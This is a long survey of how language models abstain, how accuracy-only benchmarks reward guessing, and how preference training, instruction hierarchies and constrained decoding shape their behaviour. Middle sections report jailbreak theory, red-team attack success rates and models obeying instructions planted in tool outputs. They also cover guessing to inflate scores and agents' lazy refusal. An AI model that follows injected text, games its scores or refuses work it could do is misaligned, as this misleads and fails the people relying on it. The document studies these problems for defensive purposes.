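Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with a 1% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.01 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so they may select models that guess.

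Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. By abstaining in the first test, GPT-5-mini had given up about six correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones.

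This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but nobody has directly measured how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise those scores.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, its average score for answering is

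q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it would score +0.6 and should answer.

The rule gives a model a reason to abstain but does not make its confidence accurate. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put rules of this kind in the prompts of four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of three and nine, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

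The same researchers then tried a simple fix. The model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The results below are for prompts that stated no penalty, and the shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
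|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed at least ten wrong answers per hundred questions for every model. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and seven correct ones. Every model still scored worse with the check when judged by accuracy alone. The remaining wrong answers are mostly ones the model gave consistently, which comparing answers cannot catch, just as voting could not catch shared errors in long calculations.

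### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into reinforcement learning, where it acts as a soft constraint.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". With that reward at 0.3, answering is better than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above 65%. On multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and it abstained on 41% of questions. It lost nearly one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided. That ratio is much worse than GPT-5's with the agreement check, although the questions were different and the test set had only about a hundred of them.

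The same reward made the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. Granite had been right on only 47% of questions. If it could not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, none of them would have reached the 65% threshold, and it would have received more reward by never answering.

Jha and colleagues had a different problem with open-ended mathematics questions, because Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, and here it produced no abstentions. When they first trained the model on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know", its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its correct answers from 46% to 35%.

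A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of risk, and a medical adviser needs a different penalty from a quiz player. Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any confidence threshold stated in the prompt had failed, and changing the threshold did not change the models' behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the way training usually scales rewards. The model answers a question several times, and the training method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. If six of eight answers are correct and two are wrong, a bigger penalty for the wrong answers also widens the spread, so after the division each wrong answer counts −1.73 whether the penalty was one point or nine. The size of the penalty can affect training only when the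 answers to a question include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups of answers were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. To keep the very large penalties near t = 1 from destabilising training, they also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly later. This leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated target from 10% to 90% increased their version of Qwen3-4B's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. These averages imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and correct ones from 55% to 41%. Raising the target therefore made the model's answers more accurate, but they still fell short of the 90% requested.

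Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, in four ways with three runs each, and found no consistent gain from the changes they compared. They got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector, a slightly adjusted copy of the model that estimated whether each answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The baseline, which used the original model's ratings of its own answers, adjusted to match its past accuracy, released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

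The selector had learned from TriviaQA questions. On NQ-Open, whose questions come from another source, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored below a system that always abstained. The automatic grading rejected some correct answers because they were worded differently, but a partial human review did not change either conclusion. LeCun's long-tail objection applies here, because a system that learns when to trust its answers to familiar kinds of question may still misjudge its answers to other kinds.

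### What tips a model towards answering

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that when a model guesses, something inside it has often registered that an answer is missing. They studied ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for a token that would begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the higher of the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would go on to answer.

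The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about whether they could answer. On average, though, the difference still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total that determines the next token. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each part of each layer and searched for the parts that mattered most to whether the model answers or abstains. These made up about 5% of all the parts in a typical model. The parts that push towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

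To test this, the researchers amplified each group. Making the answering parts ten times stronger almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but making the abstaining parts up to 1,000 times stronger still left many false answers.

The researchers also trained a small network to read the relevant parts of the model and decide whether to answer. It abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0% with the model's own preference, and made the right decision 81% of the time, up 12 percentage points. So models contain usable information about their own limits that they do not act on. But nearly one decision in five was still wrong, and the study set out to explain only false answers to unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to questions a model could have answered correctly, such as what the capital of Australia is.

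### Current scores

The benchmark AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores models roughly as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and discarded questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models answer without search or other tools and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

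When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by abstaining every time. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. This means that, of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 81% and either abstained or gave partly correct answers to the rest. Its wrong answers made up about 49% of all questions.

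Scores have risen considerably since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two versions are not directly comparable, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. But removing them lowered most models' scores, so it cannot account for the rise. Memorising the published questions does not seem to explain it either, since scores across 86 models were nearly the same on the public questions and on those the firm keeps private.

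The two figures for Fable 5.2 also give its error rate. If it answered 79% of questions correctly and its net score was 67, it answered 12% incorrectly. It therefore gave a false answer to 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and about one in eight of its definite answers was false. That is good enough for many purposes, and with a penalty of one point the model scores far higher than it would by always abstaining. With a penalty of nine points, the same answers would score −29 per hundred questions, although a model that knew about the higher penalty might abstain more.

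Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, so they gave false answers to at most about 4% of all questions, no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share. They also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model scored above 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits their accuracy to about 66%. One of the Gemini models may still be the better choice for someone who can look up whatever the model leaves unanswered.

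A low hallucination rate does not mean a model has much knowledge. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

### Answers based on documents

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall from its weights. Many products instead search for documents and put them in the context window, where the model can read an answer it never learned. This addresses the cause of error in the theorem, since a document can supply the missing birthday. It also lets a reader check an answer against its source. However, a model that accurately repeats a false document still states a falsehood, and a search can fail to find the answer.

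Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but point out that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful and the scoring gives no credit for "I don't know". Search also may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the question already contains the information needed.

Nguyen and colleagues used three test sets, two of which include questions that the supplied documents cannot answer. In one, a passage seems to answer the question but does not. In the other, the answer depends on several documents and one of them is missing. The weakest model, a 3-billion-weight Llama, did worse on the first test than on the second. When it was given one answerable and one unanswerable question from the first, its initial preference was correct only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the test with missing documents, the 9-billion-weight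 Qwen model's preference was correct 91% of the time.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies agents that search in several steps before they answer. If training rewards only correct answers, the agent never learns to abstain. But a reward for abstaining can lead to "lazy refusal", because writing "I don't know" is much easier than a long search. The paper's method estimates how often the model can already answer each question, sets the reward for abstaining accordingly, and changes it during training if the model's behaviour starts to collapse.

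*CalibraRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers from retrieved documents. A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model could usually have answered from the evidence it had. Adjusting the rewards for both answering and abstaining reduced calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

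An otherwise good professional document can also contain a false statement. Artificial Analysis now runs a legal benchmark of 120 private tasks in which graders check the model's work against the documents supplied with each task. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is much stricter than asking a list of separate questions, because many accurate clauses cannot make up for one invented clause.

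## Training a model to follow instructions

Developers can reward a model for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, and they use the same method to train it to keep to a word limit, refuse a dangerous request or put a company's rules ahead of a customer's wishes. A pretrained model does none of this reliably, because it has only learned to continue text. Given the line "Write a poem about autumn", it might add "Write a story about winter", as if continuing a list of school exercises.

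### From examples to rewards

Instruction training usually starts with example answers written by experts. It raises the probability of each token in them, just as pretraining does with ordinary text, and the model learns the general form of a helpful reply. But someone has to write every answer, and the examples don't show which mistakes are worse.

Comparing two answers takes less work than writing one. In preference training, the model answers the same prompt twice and a person picks the better answer. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust it until the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other:

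P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model predicts that people will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that they will choose answer A about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher than answer B. Once trained, the model can score answers that nobody has read.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, though, and with enough training the language model may drift towards strange texts that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started as, x a prompt and y an answer, training maximises

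average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ rarely gave. β sets how strongly training penalises drift from π₀. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists two alternatives to this procedure. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and best-of-N fine-tuning trains it to imitate the highest-scoring of several answers it has written.

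When a program can check whether an answer follows an instruction, it can also supply the reward for training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took requests from a public collection and added up to six compatible constraints to each, such as a maximum number of sentences. The model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. A short Python function checked each constraint, and each answer's reward was a weighted sum over the constraints it met. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

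A program applies the rule exactly but rewards only compliance with it. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many ordinary models write a usable recipe that breaks the rule, while models with this training tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. One model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model's score to the program's, so that training also rewards answers people would want.

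### Why the result is a soft constraint

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows why this training cannot produce a hard constraint. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For any model π, the objective for a prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Since KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, no model can do better than π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by some factor, and for any finite reward that factor is above zero.

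If the starting model swears in 10% of its answers and swearing lowers the reward by five points, then with β = 1 the odds of swearing fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the model swears in roughly one answer in 1,300. Halving β reduces this to about one in 200,000. Some developers set β to zero, as Pyatkin and colleagues did when they trained models with no earlier post-training. The formula no longer applies then, but the network's last step still gives every token some probability.

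One in 200,000 may be good enough for a chatbot that mustn't swear. But that is the rate for one prompt or an average over many, and someone trying to break the rule can choose the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about this case. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well behaved one:

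P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. If α is above zero, then under two further conditions there is some prompt after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as P₋. The required length of that prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so each time training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the length increases by the same amount. A protective instruction placed before the user's text also increases the required length, roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. Picking the best of n answers increases it only with the logarithm of n.

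The mixture itself assumes very little, since any distribution can be split in two. The two further conditions assume more. The components must differ by at least a fixed average amount per sentence, however long the text, and P₋ must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt. A real model might contain no component that meets the second condition. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. Their results fit the theorem but do not show that its conditions hold in general. Their measurements also suggest a conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed to elicit it.

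The theorem supports LeCun's demand for safety "by design, not by fine-tuning", though for a different reason. It concerns a distribution over text and does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. A short enough limit on prompt length could exclude the prompts that cause failure, and the proof does not cover a separate check that can withhold every answer. The theorem also does not give the rate of failure in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for such prompts.

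### Whose instructions come first

A language model used in a product receives instructions from several sources. The company that made the model has rules, the application's developer adds others, the user asks for something, and a web page or email the model reads may contain sentences phrased as commands. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each message came from, but nothing in the basic design makes the model give more weight to one source than another.

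In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training a model to prioritize instructions by their source, an order they called the instruction hierarchy. The system message came first, then the user, then the output of tools, including any document the model retrieves. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the team created synthetic conflicts between the levels and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first with examples and then with human feedback. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system message and the user.

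*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the order precisely. The procedure starts with all possible responses and goes down the levels, keeping only the responses that satisfy the instructions at each level. If that would leave no responses, the conflicting instructions are ignored. For example, if a developer requires answers in French, a user who asks for three sentences gets three sentences in French, but one who asks for English still gets French.

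Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this order of priority. They kept the tasks easy, such as including a certain word or keeping a number secret, so that a failure would nearly always mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. A second model wrote the conflicting lower-priority messages and revised them against the current version of the model in training, so the conflicts got harder as the model improved. A Python program graded the responses. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost reward if it refused them. Leaving these tasks out made the model slightly more robust but cut its helpfulness score from 0.77 to 0.61.

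| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to conflicts, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Correct responses to conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

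The human attackers were 127 paid testers who could earn bounties and revise their attempts as often as they liked. A single attempt on the trained model worked 0.4% of the time, but testers averaged about 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. When the same model also checked each response for violations, they succeeded on 7.1%. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, its success rate started low and kept climbing, though more slowly with the check in place. This is consistent with what Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies about training that makes a behaviour rare.

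Other researchers have tried to improve the ranking itself. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the fixed levels with a privilege number on each passage, so that one message can hold instructions of different rank. In the work on multi-level hierarchies, researchers trained a model on five levels and tested adding a signal to each token to show the token's source. The signal mostly changed how readily the model refused and did little to help it resolve conflicts.

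*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared models from different developers, testing 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions and running each configuration five times. Compliance with the higher-priority instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message 84.6% of the time when a user contradicted it, but followed the user's instructions only 69.6% of the time when text returned by a tool contradicted them. The two groups of tests cover partly different requirements, so the source of the contradiction does not fully explain the gap.

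Several models were better at refusing an unauthorised action than at ignoring planted text that changed the language or the facts of their answer. For an agent with access to a bank account, this is safer than the reverse, but someone who relies on a model's summary could easily be misled. Detailed warnings about untrusted text helped some models and not others. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise describes the priority of system messages as brittle, and attributes failures to models giving too much internal weight to the user's request.

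### Compliance with single instructions

IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, was the standard test of instruction following for several years. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. It no longer separates good models from bad ones, since GPT-5 scored 95.9% and some models with only two billion weights score above 80%.

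Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's constraint types. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types, and attached them to 300 unpublished requests from real users. Some of the new constraints require the answer to have two statements for every question or to copy part of the prompt. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

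Grok 4.3 now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. When Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, reviewed the results in May 2026, another Grok model had 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 77.1% and GPT-5.5 had 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put more effort into coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product.

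These rules are mostly about form. Models do much better on instructions about meaning, such as keeping up a persona or staying within a topic, which no simple program can check. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on both kinds. On average, the models met 90.6% of the requirements about meaning but only 37.5% of the requirements about form, many of which came from IFBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on form and Claude Opus 4.6 on meaning. Other language models scored the requirements about meaning. Changing the judge moved a model's score by up to 8.7 points but hardly changed the ranking.

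### Several instructions at once

Requests often contain many rules, and a document that breaks one of them may be useless. If a model keeps each of ten rules 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it keeps all ten about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). That is close to the worst case of 80%, in which it never breaks two rules in the same answer. In the best case, it breaks all ten rules whenever it breaks one, so it keeps all ten 98% of the time. To reach 98% with independent failures, it would have to keep each rule about 99.8% of the time.

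The arithmetic is the same as in LeCun's formula for errors, with rules in place of tokens, but for rules, one study has directly measured how much failures depend on each other. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types, and had a program check every rule. She computed how strongly breaking one rule was associated with breaking another, on a scale where zero means no relation and one means the two always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. Most of that came from features that rules share. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that depends on the count.

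The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all its rules at once less than half the time when the number of rules reached seven. If it followed each rule independently of the others, that would correspond to keeping each one about 90% of the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. With eight rules, the average model kept an individual rule 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising 41% to the eighth power would give less than 0.1%. The observed rate is probably higher because the average combines strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones.

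Each added rule also made the others harder to keep, lowering the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous value. The drop was about twice as large for rules about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, as for rules about words. Asking the models to plan before writing did not change how many rules they could handle. Letting them correct their answers, or try five times, raised that number by one or two. A few models may have scored too low because they often failed to mark where their answer began, so the program may have graded their working notes too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, marked its answer only 47% of the time.

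ComplexIF spreads its rules over a conversation of four to ten user messages and grades only the final response. To confirm that each task was possible, Xu and colleagues had a strong model try it up to eight times and kept the task only if at least one attempt met every requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on rules of form, at 48.4%. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Reasoning in writing before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. Developers have since released stronger models than those in either study, but models will still follow several rules together less often than a single rule unless their failures fall on the same responses or become extremely rare.

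The length of the conversation made no difference in ComplexIF, where models kept a rule from the first message as often as one from the last, but it does matter over longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected rules that people had given to chatbots and tested 11 models on conversations of 50 user messages. With a single rule throughout, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user added the rules one by one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule and 40% when rules accumulated.

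When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to where it had been at the start. Self-conditioning, the tendency of models to repeat their own mistakes, may explain part of this. In SEQUOR, a model's earlier violations stay in the conversation, but they are violations of the old rule. In ComplexIF, a different, strong model wrote all the earlier replies. Neither study tested this explanation, and models may also lose track of instructions in long sessions for other reasons.

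### The long tail of unfamiliar requests

In their conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun and Manyika return to the long-tail objection LeCun had put to Fridman. LeCun adds that having experts write the answers becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions widens. He says a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a basic question if nobody trained it on that version of the question.

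The part of this objection about cost is weaker now that programs can supply rewards, since one checking function can grade any number of answers. The part about coverage is harder to answer. If LeCun is right, training a model on some instructions should do little to help it follow others, and small changes to a familiar request should cause failures.

The results on the first point are mixed. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The training removed more than half of the failures on familiar constraints and about a quarter of those on unfamiliar ones. Models generalised better when their training was more varied. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one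 whose training included those limits. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar result. Its training covered five types of constraint, and compliance also improved on most of the other types in IFEval, though less than on those five. OpenAI's training on instruction priority generalized further. GPT-5-Mini was trained on simple tasks graded by a program, and afterwards it also did better at a task no program can grade, following written safety policies.

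OpenAI's models have also improved on IFBench, from below 50% for GPT-4.1 in mid-2025 to 75.9% for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. This improvement counts against a strict reading of LeCun's objection. The public release of the constraints in July 2025 weakens this evidence, because developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether models still follow instructions when a prompt changes slightly. They wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Some variants reworded the request, some added a harmless extra instruction, and others changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model passed only if it followed the instructions in the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but its score fell from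 95.9% on the originals alone to 78.4% on this stricter test. The score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

If GPT-5's failures were independent, a 95.9% success rate would mean that about 34% of requests fail in at least one of ten versions. Only about one in five does, so the failures cluster on certain requests. LeCun is right that the tail exists and that a high score on familiar prompts overstates a model's reliability. But he calls the output there "nonsense", which is too strong for most of these failures, since they answer the right question but break a rule about form. IFBench's rules are also deliberately unusual, so its scores underestimate how often models follow everyday requests.

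Dong and colleagues tried three ways to make models more consistent: predicting which prompts would fail, further training, and generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones. The last worked best. Without changing the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small model, it made that model more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B, which had been the most reliable open model in the study.

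## Enforcing constraints while the text is generated

Software can act before each token to keep the model from starting a continuation that breaks a rule, instead of rejecting a bad answer after the model has written it. This works without changing the model and turns many rules of form, which models often fail to follow, into hard constraints.

### Masking forbidden tokens

Suppose a program needs a date written like 2026-12-05, and the model has produced "2026-". If each token is one character, the next must be 0 or 1. In token masking, or constrained decoding, a checker marks every token in the vocabulary that could still lead to a valid output before each token is sampled. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. If the model gave "0" a probability of 0.3 and "1" a probability of 0.2,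 these become 0.6 and 0.4.

For a simple pattern such as a date, the checker can be a finite automaton, which is a list of states with rules for moving from one to the next. Program code and other nested text need a grammar and a parser, which also keeps track of open brackets. A parser reads whole units such as keywords and numbers, but a model's token may contain only part of a unit, or several units. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as the main source of complexity in such systems.

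Every output that a masked model finishes is valid, but the model may not finish. A length limit can cut the text off while a bracket is still open. A checker that looks only for immediate errors can also reach a point where it allows no token. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the system then has to backtrack.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, and a mask that enforces a date format would have allowed all three. A mask can even cause false statements if the format has no entry for "unknown", because the model then can't abstain. Designers can fix that by adding such an entry.

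A mask also helps only if its rule suits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies how well the programs a constraint allows match the programs a task needs. When the two matched well, masking helped Gemma-2-2B, a small model, more than it helped the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Masking also changes how often the model writes each valid output. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second is 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. A rule requires the text to end in 1.

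| Output | Model on its own | Exact conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| A1 | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| B0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| B1 | 9% | 50% | 10% |

Exact conditioning removes the invalid outputs and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions. A1 and B1 were equally likely, so each should appear half the time. The mask allows both A and B at the first step, because a 1 can follow either, and the model picks A nine times out of ten. The mask then forces a 1, which the model would have written after A only one time in ten, so A1 appears 90% of the time. In a real system, A might be the start of a database query that the model would usually finish with a command the grammar doesn't allow. The mask blocks that command, so the model has to finish the query with an ending it would rarely have chosen.

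The distortion can be larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five random binary digits under a rule that allows only 00000 and strings starting with 1. The 17 valid strings should be equally common, but with masking the model writes 00000 half the time.

To avoid the distortion, the software would have to take account of what is likely to happen later. Let c(text) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from that text, ends with a valid output. Then

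p(next token | valid output) = p(next token) × c(text + next token) / c(text)

In the example, c is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Before the first token, c is 0.18, and dividing each product by this gives each output a probability of one half.

Calculating c means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that such quantities are often provably hard even to approximate for an autoregressive model. Rejection sampling gives the exact distribution without calculating c, by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid output. A valid output takes 1/c attempts on average, which is between five and six here but would be a million if only one output in a million were valid.

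### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

In 2024, Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding, which learns c from repeated draws. It initially treats every allowed token as certain to lead to a valid output, so the first draw is the same as with masking. Writing A1 once shows that only a tenth of the probability after A was valid, so the method lowers its estimate there to 0.1. In the example, the distribution is exact once the method has also tried B. On a real grammar, learning c takes many draws and has to start again for each prompt. Özgü and colleagues found the method up to 20 times slower than masking, and their averages imply that its outputs were further from the exact distribution.

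Their own method, SHIM, trains a small predictor in advance to estimate c from the parser's state and the proposed next token. For training data, they had the model generate 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar and noted which were valid. Measured by KL divergence, SHIM's output was four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The predictor only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the guarantee remains. The tests measured how closely the output followed the model's own probabilities, not whether the answers were correct.

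Another approach calculates c exactly, but for a simpler model. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Ctrl-G, which trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. In a hidden Markov model, one of a fixed number of hidden states is assumed to summarise everything written so far. This lets a computer calculate the chance of meeting a rule by working backwards from the end of the text, without listing every ending. According to *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025), the rules can require certain phrases or set a word count. Developers have to train the extra model and express the rule as a finite automaton, and the result is only an estimate for the language model itself. Because properties such as style and safety have no simple logical definition, the hidden Markov model in *TRACE* provides a soft constraint on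 them.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model's weights with reinforcement learning while the mask is on, so the model can learn which allowed tokens lead to good complete outputs.

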